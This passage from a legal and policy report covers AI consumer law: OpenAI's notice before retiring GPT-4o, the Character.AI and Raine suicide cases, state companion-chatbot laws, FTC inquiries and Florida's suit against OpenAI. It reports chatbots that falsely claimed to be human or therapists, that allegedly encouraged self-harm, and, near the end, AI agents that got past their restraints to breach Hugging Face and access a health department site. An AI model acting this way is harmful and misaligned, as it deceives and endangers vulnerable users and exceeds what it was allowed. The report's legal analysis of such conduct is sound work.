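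OpenAI (2026) gave that notice on 29 January 2026, saying it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. The company explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Pandit and colleagues cite a figure of more than 700 million users, of whom 0.1% would be roughly 700,000 people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among those who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying users.

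TechRadar reported renewed anger, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described people trying to recreate the model.

Fifteen days' notice probably satisfied OpenAI's contract with its American users. The contract requires 30 days' notice of harmful changes to the terms, but OpenAI had changed the product, not the terms. It also requires notice and a refund of prepaid fees when OpenAI discontinues a service, but ChatGPT continued. Altman's promise was probably not part of the contract, because he made it in a social media post and the contract has a clause making it the entire agreement between the parties.

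European subscribers had a better argument, because OpenAI promises them 30 days' notice of "changes that materially adversely impact you", in a clause that covers both the terms and the services. If that wording was already in force in January, OpenAI gave those who depended on GPT-4o 15 days' notice instead of the 30 it owed them. They would still struggle to put a value on the missing 15 days, and might recover no more than part of a month's fee.

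Anthropic's American terms would have allowed it to remove a model without notice. Both Anthropic and Google make an exception for legal requirements, so their users have no right to a warning if a government orders them to withdraw a model.

### What business customers get

Companies that rent a model through the programming interface are treated better. Under *Deprecations*, OpenAI's retirement policy for these customers, they get at least six months' notice for a standard model and three months for a specialised variant, though they may get only two weeks for a preview. The travel firm with the booking assistant would have time to test a replacement on its fare codes. GPT-4o stayed available through the interface in February. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI also let business and education customers keep it in their custom chatbots until 3 April.

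Business customers have more control over their data too. Anthropic trains on their data only if they opt in, whereas consumers have to opt out. In late 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would defend business customers against copyright claims over what their models produce. Anthropic asks consumers, by contrast, to indemnify it. The largest customers can usually negotiate further terms, such as guaranteed uptime, with bill credits when the service fails. A small firm normally has to accept the standard contract.

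Self-employed people can face less favourable business terms even on an ordinary subscription. A freelance translator in Lyon who uses ChatGPT for her work, for example, falls under a business addendum to OpenAI's European terms. The addendum caps OpenAI's liability at the greater of 12 months' fees or $100 and requires disputes to be heard in San Francisco courts. If one of her clients sued OpenAI over a translation, she would have to cover the company's costs as far as the law allows.

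## Companion chatbots: the Character.AI cases and the state laws that followed

Terms of service protect a provider less against children, because American law generally lets a minor cancel a contract. When Megan Garcia sued the owner of Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, she cancelled on his behalf any agreement he had made with the company. Character.AI is the best-known companion chatbot service, meaning one people use for an ongoing personal relationship with a chatbot. Her case probably produced the first American ruling on whether a chatbot's maker can be liable for a user's suicide. State lawmakers have since proposed rules against many of the features she complained about.

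### Character.AI and its young users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed chatbots at Google, and in 2021 they wanted to release one, LaMDA, to the public. Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November to found Character Technologies, which launched Character.AI about a year later. This account comes from Garcia's complaint, as summarised in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). At that stage the court had to assume her allegations were true, and no trial ever tested them.

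Users of the app talk to "characters", which imitate fictional people, celebrities, teachers or therapists. Users can also create a character by giving it a name and a description, although the company's model determines most of what the character says. According to the complaint, characters stuttered to seem nervous, wrote "Uhm", and showed moving dots as if someone were typing. Many insisted they were real people. The app was free, with a faster version for $9.99 a month, and was rated for ages 12 and over until August 2024.

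Google supplied Character.AI with cloud computing from May 2023. In August 2024, it licensed the company's model in a deal worth $2.7 billion and rehired both founders.

Sewell Setzer III began using Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters modelled on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were romantic and sexual. He became withdrawn and gave up basketball. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they took away his phone. Five days later he found it and promised one of the characters that he would come home. He asked how the character would respond if he could come home right now. The chatbot's reply began "please do", and he died by suicide moments later.

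A claim based only on that reply would be difficult, because the words do not mention death and might belong to a love scene. But Garcia also complained that the app itself did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report a problem, imitated human mannerisms, and did not let users filter out indecent content.

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in autumn 2024. A year later, in *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), she told a US Senate subcommittee that her lawyers had seen her son's last messages but she had still not been allowed to read them, because the company claimed them as trade secrets. A bereaved parent may therefore need a court's help to learn what the chatbot wrote.

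### A product, as far as its design goes

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. The companies had argued that Character.AI was a service, which would rule out strict product liability. That form of liability requires no proof of carelessness but applies only to products.

American courts usually refuse to treat words and ideas as products. They have rejected claims that a video game or a *Dungeons & Dragons* book drove someone to violence or suicide. But in 2022 a Florida trial court held that the Lyft app was a product in a case where a pedestrian claimed that its design had distracted the driver who hit him. Conway similarly treated Character.AI as a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app, but not so far as they arose from the ideas or expressions in it.

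This split works well for some of her complaints. The company could add an age check, for example, without changing any conversation. The split works badly for the human mannerisms, because "Uhm" is both a design choice and a word the chatbot writes. Eric Goldman, an internet law professor, thinks the split fails altogether. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, and that its design is itself a form of expression.

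Even if an app is a product, the claimant must show a defect. *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire*, by the American technology policy group Public Knowledge, describes a design defect as one that makes the product unreasonably dangerous. The defect must have existed when the product left the developer's control, and it must have caused injury when the product was used as intended. Courts commonly ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect, or whether the design's risks outweighed its benefits. Under the second test, a claimant has a stronger case if she can point to a safer alternative.

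Garcia could point to some plausible alternative designs. A character could admit to being software when a user sincerely asks, or stop a romantic role-play with someone who says he is 14, and most adult customers would lose little. It would be much harder to argue that human-like conversation is itself a defect, because people use the product for that conversation. The requirement about a product leaving the developer's control also fits a hosted chatbot poorly, because the model never leaves the company's computers and the company may change it between conversations.

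Causation would probably have been the hardest issue at trial. The therapist had diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder, and the companies could have argued that he turned to the app because he was already unhappy. Garcia would have replied that a safer app would have alerted someone.

Garcia's negligence claim survived too. The companies argued that they had no special relationship with the boy that would oblige them to protect him, and Garcia conceded that they never had physical custody of him. Conway instead based the duty on Florida's rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions. She found it enough for now that Garcia alleged that the companies knew the dangers when they released the app. The wellbeing app in the Ada Lovelace Institute's study raised a similar question under English law that no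 court has answered.

Conway also allowed a claim that the company had failed to warn parents. She allowed another under Florida's law against deceptive and unfair practices, based on characters that claimed to be human or posed as therapists. She dismissed only the claim that the companies had intentionally caused Garcia emotional distress. Florida law usually requires physical contact for such a claim, and the conduct was directed at her son rather than at her.

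### Google as supplier of the model

Google had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway allowed claims against it on two theories. The first was that Google could be liable in the same way as the maker of a faulty car part that causes a crash. Garcia alleged that the underlying model was built at Google and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing. The second was that Google knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. Google's own researchers had warned that people might read too much into a chatbot's words.

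Goldman fears that any company that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for their products. Developers might then stop offering access to outsiders, which would hurt firms like the travel company with the booking assistant. But Conway's reasoning was narrower. She said it would not be enough for the startup to have used similar technology that Google had made public, and she contrasted Google's tailored help with services open to everyone. A developer that rents the same model to every customer on standard terms would have a better defence than Google did, though the ruling does not guarantee it would win.

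### Whether the chatbot's words are protected speech

The companies' main defence was the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech. They argued that the chatbot's users had a right to receive its words, not that the chatbot itself had rights. Conway agreed that the company could raise the users' right on their behalf.

She was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the words were speech. In her view, speech expresses something, and the companies had not explained why words put together by a language model do so. She relied on a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves content decisions to an AI tool.

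Free-speech lawyers disliked this part of the order most. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the American civil liberties group FIRE, calls the analysis cursory and notes that the company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, also says the judge was wrong. Goldman says that stringing words together is speech, and that the real question is who is speaking.

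The critics are probably right that chatbot output can count as speech. People read it for ideas and stories, as they do novels, and a state that banned chatbots from criticising its governor would surely have a First Amendment problem. But this would not have ended Garcia's case, because courts can punish some false statements made to sell a service. A company that advertises a licensed therapist has no general right to supply an unlicensed one. Whether Character.AI did that is open to dispute, since Goldman sees its therapist characters as gameplay.

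Goldman also argued that an app cannot be defective for lacking an age check because, "until we hear otherwise", the First Amendment bars the government from requiring one. About a month after the ruling, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on websites with a large share of sexual material harmful to minors. The decision weakens his argument, although it concerned pornography sites and most chatbots are far more varied.

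### Section 230

Conway's order does not discuss Section 230, which gives websites immunity for their users' posts. The statute treats anyone responsible even in part for creating a piece of information as a provider of it. Character.AI's model wrote the messages that Sewell received, so the company would have struggled to attribute them to another person.

The company has a stronger Section 230 defense when a user created the character. If a user writes a description of a cruel boyfriend and a teenager then talks to him, some of the cruelty comes from the user who wrote the description. But the model writes every reply, and the description may be only a few sentences long. Some courts have also held that Section 230 does not cover complaints about a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed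 and allegedly encouraged reckless driving.

The speech defence is also hard to combine with Section 230, which protects companies only for content that someone else provided. A company that calls the chatbot's replies its own expression can hardly claim that protection. Goldman suggests that the companies relied on their users' right to listen partly to avoid saying who was speaking.

### The settlements and the cases against OpenAI

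Higher courts never reviewed these rulings. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Settling spared the families years of litigation and the risk of losing, but it left only one trial judge's preliminary order, which other courts may follow or ignore.

*Raine v. OpenAI* might produce a fuller answer. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued in San Francisco that August. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and later confided in it. The complaint alleges that the chatbot discouraged him from turning to his family and discussed how he might end his life. He was using GPT-4o, which other users later demanded back because of its warmth. His parents claim that OpenAI designed the model to make users emotionally dependent.

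The legal claims resemble Garcia's, and the defendants again include a founder, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, but OpenAI does not sell ChatGPT as a companion. OpenAI denied responsibility and cited its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using the service for self-harm. It also raised Section 230. It said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. If so, OpenAI can show that its safeguard worked as designed, but his parents can equally argue that a system that detected the danger so often should have done more than repeat that advice.

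Raine still appears to be undecided. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described several such suits before a San Francisco court in November 2026, with OpenAI's legal responsibility still unresolved. Tech Justice Law (2026), an American legal group, announced three new suits there in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In another case, covered in Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026), a father alleges that Google's Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. Neither ChatGPT nor Gemini is primarily a companion product, which matters for the state laws discussed below.

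### The bankruptcy and the sale of users' chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Bankruptcy normally halts private lawsuits against a company and leaves claimants to share its remaining assets with other creditors. A family that had not yet sued might therefore recover very little, even with a right to compensation.

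The company's assets included its users' conversations. The state attorneys general said the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them minors'. Some users had treated the characters as therapists or romantic partners. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*, describes a chatbot that posed as a therapist during a test by consumer groups and promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me".

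US bankruptcy law allows such a sale, restricting it mainly where the company's privacy policy promised not to transfer customers' personal data. Even then, a judge can approve the sale after appointing a privacy ombudsman and hearing objections, unless someone shows that it would break another law. Users therefore depend heavily on a policy written by the company, which is unlikely to include a chatbot's promise of secrecy during a conversation.

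Thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia asked for nine conditions on any sale of Character.AI. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the 48-page contract the company offered bidders. In mid-November the company chose an opening bidder for the app and its data, a day-old firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, which offered $10 million. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that the company tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge made the company name the backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors. By then, 42 attorneys general had asked the court to block the sale.

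Smirks and Pangs won the auction in December with a bid of more than 32 million dollars. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer will keep the service running, so user data will transfer with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18. Disney won a separate licence to some of the company's intellectual property, along with certain legal claims, for 20 million dollars. The bankruptcy court still had to approve both deals at a hearing on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete them at the end of the month.

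Leaving out the minors' accounts is a real concession, and the attorneys general probably deserve some credit for it, but it protects only the minors the company has identified. A 15-year-old who signed up as 19 may have her chats transferred with the adults'. The sale also includes the AI models, and deleting an account does not remove what a model has already learned from it. Jones wanted the court to delay the sale until it knew whether the company had trained the models on data it had no right to collect. Adults get less protection, since their conversations go to the new owner unless the court decides otherwise.

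### What California requires

The lawsuits showed state legislators which features to regulate. California's SB 243, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to "companion chatbots", broadly those that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. If a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say clearly that it is AI. The operator must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must publish this procedure and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals it made.

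When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for such users or telling them to engage in sexually explicit conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees.

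In Sewell's case, the crisis referral might have mattered, because his mother said the chatbot never told him to talk to a human. The reminders might have done less. According to the complaint, he was too young to understand that the character was not real, and a notice every three hours would not obviously have fixed that. The rule on sexual content appears not to cover most of what he experienced, because written role-play is neither an image nor an instruction to do anything.

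SB 243 also relies on crisis referrals, and if OpenAI's account of Raine is accurate, more than 100 of them did not prevent a boy's suicide. That is a good reason to require more than referrals when a user keeps returning to the subject of suicide. One case doesn't show that referrals are useless, though, because nobody hears about the users who call the number and recover.

### Nearly a hundred bills

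Four other states passed chatbot laws in 2025. *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), by the Future of Privacy Forum, an American data policy think tank, counted 98 more bills in 34 states early in 2026, and three federal proposals. Democrats introduced 53% of the chatbot bills and Republicans 46%, so this is one of the few areas of AI policy with wide support in both parties.

The Future of Privacy Forum groups the bills' contents under six themes. Nearly every bill deals with transparency, usually by requiring a notice that the user is talking to a machine. A South Carolina bill would repeat the notice during conversations, while a Pennsylvania bill would require it only every three hours. Almost all the bills that are advancing cover content safety, mostly through crisis referrals, and some also restrict features that reward long conversations. Age checks and limits on minors' access are a third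 theme, but few of the advancing bills require strict age verification. Other bills would stop chatbots from posing as licensed professionals or limit what companies may do with chat records. The last theme is liability and enforcement, and most bills leave enforcement to the state attorney general.

Most of the safety rules take effect only after a user has shown distress. The think tank found no bill that would make a chatbot end a dangerous conversation or limit session length. There may be good reasons for this, since a person in crisis might feel abandoned if the chatbot suddenly stopped replying, and a time limit would also cut off an adult writing a novel. But Garcia and the Raines complained about months of growing attachment, which responses to individual messages do little to address.

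### How a definition creates a gap

About half of the chatbot bills introduced in 2026 cover companion chatbots only. The Future of Privacy Forum identifies three influential definitions of a companion chatbot. California's law defines it by what it can do. New York's defines it by how it behaves, for instance whether it remembers the user between sessions or starts emotional conversations. The GUARD Act, a proposed federal law, defines it by what the company designed or marketed it for.

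Some consumer advocates would drop the distinction. The *People-First Chatbot Bill*, model legislation that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's group Fairplay, applies to every chatbot and every user. The table shows how these four approaches would probably treat three products.

| Definition | Character.AI | ChatGPT | The travel firm's booking assistant |
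|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (California) | Yes | Probably | No, if it only does customer service |
| Behaviour (New York) | Yes | Depends on features such as memory | Probably not |
| Intent (GUARD Act, proposed) | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Any chatbot (People-First bill) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The ChatGPT column matters most because Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork, and his parents say it became his confidant. A law that covered only chatbots that companies intended as companions might have protected Sewell but not Adam. It would also give companies a reason to describe a companion as a general assistant, much as the maker of a wellbeing app can avoid British medical device rules by not calling it medical.

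A broad definition also has drawbacks. If every chatbot must monitor for suicidal thoughts, a travel firm has to build or buy a detection system even if its chatbot only answers questions about luggage. California exempts customer service chatbots for this reason, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that many bills do not say whether a chatbot keeps its exemption if it also chats about other things. A sensible compromise would be to cover any chatbot that can hold an open-ended conversation and exempt those that refuse to discuss anything outside their task.

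### Google's part in the state bills

Some of the narrower wording may reflect the industry's wishes. *Six states, one playbook*, a March 2026 article in the AI policy news outlet Transformer, examined bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho. All six closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed but added protections for companies.

Every bill except Georgia's exempted chatbots built into another service, which could exclude popular products from Meta and Google. A teenager might then get suicide safeguards in a standalone app but not when using the same model inside a social network. The bills also limited who could sue, and the strictest allowed only the attorney general to do so. They applied the rules for children only under narrow conditions. Arizona's rules covered "an account holder who is a minor", which leaves out a child who uses a free chatbot without an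 account.

Google had publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and one of its representatives proposed changes to the text at a hearing in Hawaii. Neither Google nor the sponsoring legislators answered Transformer's questions about whether the company had helped write the bills. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, said he had not seen a model bill. He added that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it worked with lawmakers on individual provisions.

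Some coordination seems likely, because copying Oregon's law cannot explain similar exemptions that it did not contain. But this does not prove that Google drafted the bills. Legislators often copy one another, and companies are entitled to comment on laws that will bind them.

Some of the exemptions are easier to defend than others. Bagchi argues that a company cannot verify that a user is a minor without invading everyone's privacy, and the Character.AI sale shows what can happen to sensitive data once a company holds it. California's law also applies its rules for minors only when the operator knows the user's age. No similar argument supports the exemption for chatbots inside other services, because being part of a larger app does not make a conversation safer.

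The restriction on private lawsuits probably matters less to families like Garcia's, who can still sue under ordinary liability law unless a bill also removes that right. It matters more for smaller breaches, such as a missing notice, because nobody would sue over them without fixed damages like California's $1,000, and an attorney general may not have the staff to pursue them.

### What the consumer groups want

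The People-First bill treats chatbots as products, the position Garcia had to argue for in court. EPIC compares chatbots to chargers that catch fire and airbags that fail to open. The bill would bar chatbots from claiming to give qualified medical or legal advice and require companies to say clearly that a chatbot is not human. It would leave existing law on negligence, product liability and deception in place.

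Its most distinctive part is its treatment of data. Companies could not use chat logs for targeted advertising, and they would face limits on using personal data in ways that make a chatbot more companion-like and manipulative. These limits address the gradual attachment that crisis referrals miss, since users can more easily become attached to a chatbot that remembers their fears and affections. They would also make chatbots less useful to people who want them to remember things, including lonely adults who understand what they are talking to. It is much less clear that legislators should make that trade for adults than for 14-year-olds.

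### Whether the laws change products

There is little evidence yet, and most of it concerns timing. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a much stricter step than SB 243 requires. Both changes came before that law took effect, so the lawsuits and the publicity around them seem to have influenced these two companies before the law did. However, Character.AI announced its change about two weeks after California's governor signed the bill, and may have expected stricter laws to follow.

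The companies' lobbying is indirect evidence that the laws matter, since Google would have little reason to want changes to rules that didn't affect it. But a rule can burden companies without making anyone safer, and the reports that California will collect from 2027 may not show whether the laws improve safety. They will state how often chatbots referred people to crisis services. That number could rise because detection had improved, because more users were in distress, or because chatbots had begun giving out the hotline number in response to minor complaints. To find out whether the laws work, the state would need to test the chatbots directly, for example by having researchers pose as distressed teenagers in long conversations before and after a rule takes effect.

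## Consumer law enforcement: the Federal Trade Commission and Florida's suit against OpenAI

A family that sues over a death has to prove that the chatbot caused it. A public authority enforcing consumer law can often act with less evidence, because a misleading advertisement is unlawful even if nobody can trace an injury to it. In the United States, the main enforcers are the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general. Both now use laws written for ordinary products against frontier developers. In September 2026, Florida asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

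### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", wording that Congress added in 1938. The states have similar statutes.

The FTC considers a company's statement, omission or practice deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what consumers choose. The FTC does not have to show that the company intended to mislead anyone or that anyone suffered a loss.

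Suppose a company sells parents a homework chatbot for 10 dollars a month and advertises it as "safe for teenagers". In the company's own tests, a user who claims to be 14 and asks how to lose weight quickly gets a starvation diet one time in five. The advertisement is probably deceptive, because a reasonable parent would take "safe" to rule out such advice, and safety is a large part of what the parent is paying for. A warning in the terms of service that answers may be wrong would not help much, since small print does not usually correct a misleading headline. The company would have a better defence if it had said only that it "cares about safety", because a court might dismiss that as a vague boast.

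If the company drops the slogan and makes no claim about teenagers, the FTC can still try to show that selling the chatbot is unfair. Under a test Congress added to the Act in 1994, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

An eating disorder is clearly a substantial injury. The FTC has said that emotional distress alone ordinarily is not, so a case based on the lonely user of the British wellbeing app might fail on this requirement. Parents could not reasonably avoid the injury, because they have not seen the company's tests and mostly do not see the chats. The benefits are harder to judge. The chatbot helps with homework, but it would still do so if the company blocked diet advice to minors, and having such an easy fix available makes the company's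 position weak. If the only fix were to demand identity documents from every user, adults would lose some privacy and the balance would be closer.

Florida's law is broader. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI cites the same three-part test and an older one from the state's courts. Under the older test, a practice is unfair if it conflicts with settled public policy and is also unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. This gives judges more discretion, so companies have less warning of what will count as unfair.

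States can also have stronger financial remedies than the FTC. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court took away its quickest way to get refunds for consumers. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a violation is wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

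### The FTC's inquiries

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. The companies were Alphabet (Google's parent), Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before and after release, make money from users' engagement, enforce age limits and inform parents. It issued the orders under a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone, and it can use what it learns in later cases.

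The 2026 inquiries are closer to enforcement. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that in mid-October the FTC confirmed it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, in an investigation that began in the summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that later that month the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

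A subpoena does not establish that anyone broke the law. Some safety incidents may also be hard to pursue under consumer law. The FTC has an ordinary deception case if a company advertised safeguards it did not have. But when a model breaks into another firm's computers, the victim may never have bought anything from the developer or seen its advertising. The FTC might then argue unfairness, as it has against companies whose poor security exposed their customers' data, but it would have to identify consumers injured by the break-in.

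### Obeying state law as possible deception

The FTC has also proposed using deception law in a way that would discourage some state regulation of AI. It issued a draft policy statement on 1 July 2026, following President Trump's December 2025 executive order. According to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026), the agency reasons that users expect the most accurate and faithful answer a model can give. A company that quietly steers answers towards some other goal may therefore deceive them, even if it does so to comply with a state law.

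A state might forbid the use of hiring software that disadvantages any racial group, even unintentionally. If a developer adjusts its model's rankings of job applicants to comply with that law and does not tell the employers who use the model, the FTC could treat the adjustment as deception.

In an analysis cited by PYMNTS, the law firm Sheppard Mullin objects that the proposal leaves developers facing conflicting state and federal requirements. The conflict may be smaller than it sounds, because a company can normally avoid deceiving people by telling them what it has done, and few states would forbid it to explain how it complies with their law. California's companion chatbot law even requires operators to publish their procedure for dealing with suicidal users.

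The assumption about what users expect is a bigger problem. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and most users know this. A homework chatbot that refuses to give a 14-year-old a starvation diet is not following her request faithfully, but few parents would feel deceived. The FTC would need evidence of what a given product's users believe, which a policy statement cannot provide. A policy statement also does not bind the courts. Companies can learn from it which cases the agency might bring, and that may be enough to make a cautious developer complain to state legislators.

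### What Florida alleges

On 1 June 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued five OpenAI entities and Sam Altman in a state court in Highlands County. In the complaint, he denies OpenAI's claim that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default."

Much of the complaint compares OpenAI's advertising with ChatGPT's performance. OpenAI promoted ChatGPT for running a 2,000-acre farm, managing users' health and planning travel, and Altman described GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state says these advertisements did not mention that ChatGPT makes things up. It cites lawyers whom courts fined for relying on invented cases, and a Texas teenager who died after ChatGPT allegedly told him he could safely combine two drugs.

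The complaint also describes a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 that killed two people. The alleged gunman had asked ChatGPT how many victims would bring him notoriety, and minutes before the shooting, ChatGPT explained how to operate his gun. A separate criminal investigation of OpenAI began after prosecutors read those chats, according to a press release from the Florida Attorney General.

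Florida says that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check and that tens of thousands of its users in the state are under 13. OpenAI's parental controls are optional, since a teenager's account does not have to be linked to a parent's.

Several of the studies concern companion or therapy chatbots in general, so they show little about ChatGPT. Another found that people who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, but this may be because lonely people use it more. The best evidence comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group whose researchers posed as teenagers and got ChatGPT to write plans for drug use and extreme diets, as well as suicide notes in the name of a 13-year-old girl. But the group published its results in August 2025, a month before OpenAI introduced the parental controls. Repeating the test would help Florida show that a claim still online in June 2026 was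 false.

### Ten counts and what they would require

The complaint has ten counts, which the table groups by legal theory.

| Theory | Main allegation | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive practices; fraud | OpenAI called ChatGPT safe and reliable while knowing otherwise | Some of the claims are vague |
| Unfair practices | Weak age checks, hurried testing, features that encourage compulsive use | The court may weigh the benefits to millions of users |
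| Unconscionable practices | Take-it-or-leave-it terms for a dangerous product | The usual test concerns contract terms, not safety |
| Children's data, as an unfair practice | OpenAI collects data from under-13s without parental consent | For a general service, the state must show actual knowledge that a user is a child |
| Negligence; gross negligence | Careless design and testing | The state must link OpenAI's conduct to particular harms |
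| Product liability, for design and for missing warnings | ChatGPT is less safe than consumers expect | The court may not accept that ChatGPT is a product |
| Public nuisance | ChatGPT harms public health in Florida | Courts disagree about using this theory against products |

The deception count looks strongest, because Florida can compare OpenAI's statements with test results. "Helps keep teens safe" is more specific than a slogan about caring, although OpenAI will presumably stress the word "helps". Florida weakens its case by also calling ChatGPT's use of "I" a false claim to be human. Most adults know they are talking to a machine, so the pronoun is unlikely to mislead a reasonable consumer.

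Florida also wants Altman to pay personally. It alleges that he chose which features to release and overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o. OpenAI allegedly evaluated the model for one week so that it could launch a day before a Google release. These allegations about Altman's own decisions matter because a chief executive is not liable merely for holding the job.

The state seeks damages, civil penalties and a permanent order against the practices it describes. The penalties would depend heavily on how a court counts violations. At $10,000 per violation, ten misleading posts would come to $100,000, and a million misled users would come to $10 billion.

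### OpenAI's response and the injunction request

OpenAI replied in June that it trains its models to be safe and that they decline to help in some dangerous conversations, according to eWeek's *Florida Sues OpenAI Over Child Safety Concerns*. In separate private suits over the university shooting, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

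OpenAI first transferred Florida's case to federal court, arguing that it raised questions of federal law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The count on children's data relies on a federal statute, but only as evidence that the conduct is unfair under state law. By 10 September the federal court had decided that it lacked jurisdiction and sent the case back, according to Mealey's' *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The dispute over jurisdiction had taken up most of the summer.

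On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. According to *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026), the injunction would require OpenAI to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, stop misrepresenting its safety and stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. It would also bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails.

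The motion supports that last request with incidents in which OpenAI's agents got past their restraints. They include a breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. The motion also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, Walker and Lotz (2026) add that most of those examined so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

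Florida points out that OpenAI's leaders have themselves called for restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." OpenAI answered that it wants policies that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company". An order against OpenAI alone would leave its competitors free to continue, so this is a fair objection to the remedy, but it is not a defence to a charge of false advertising.

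The request to control model development stretches consumer law far. Florida's statute covers "trade or commerce", which it defines as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing goods and services. Training a model is none of these, and a model still in training has no customers to mislead. The state might do better with its nuisance claim, or by asking only that OpenAI not offer an unchecked model in Florida. The request about minors fits the statute much better because it concerns whom OpenAI serves in the state.

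Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026), a case tracker, lists the matter as under deliberation and records no ruling on the motion.

### Other states

Attorneys general elsewhere have mostly pursued narrower cases. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarising patients' records and advertised an error rate of less than one in 100,000. Such a specific claim is comparatively easy to investigate for deception, because the state can ask how the company calculated the figure.

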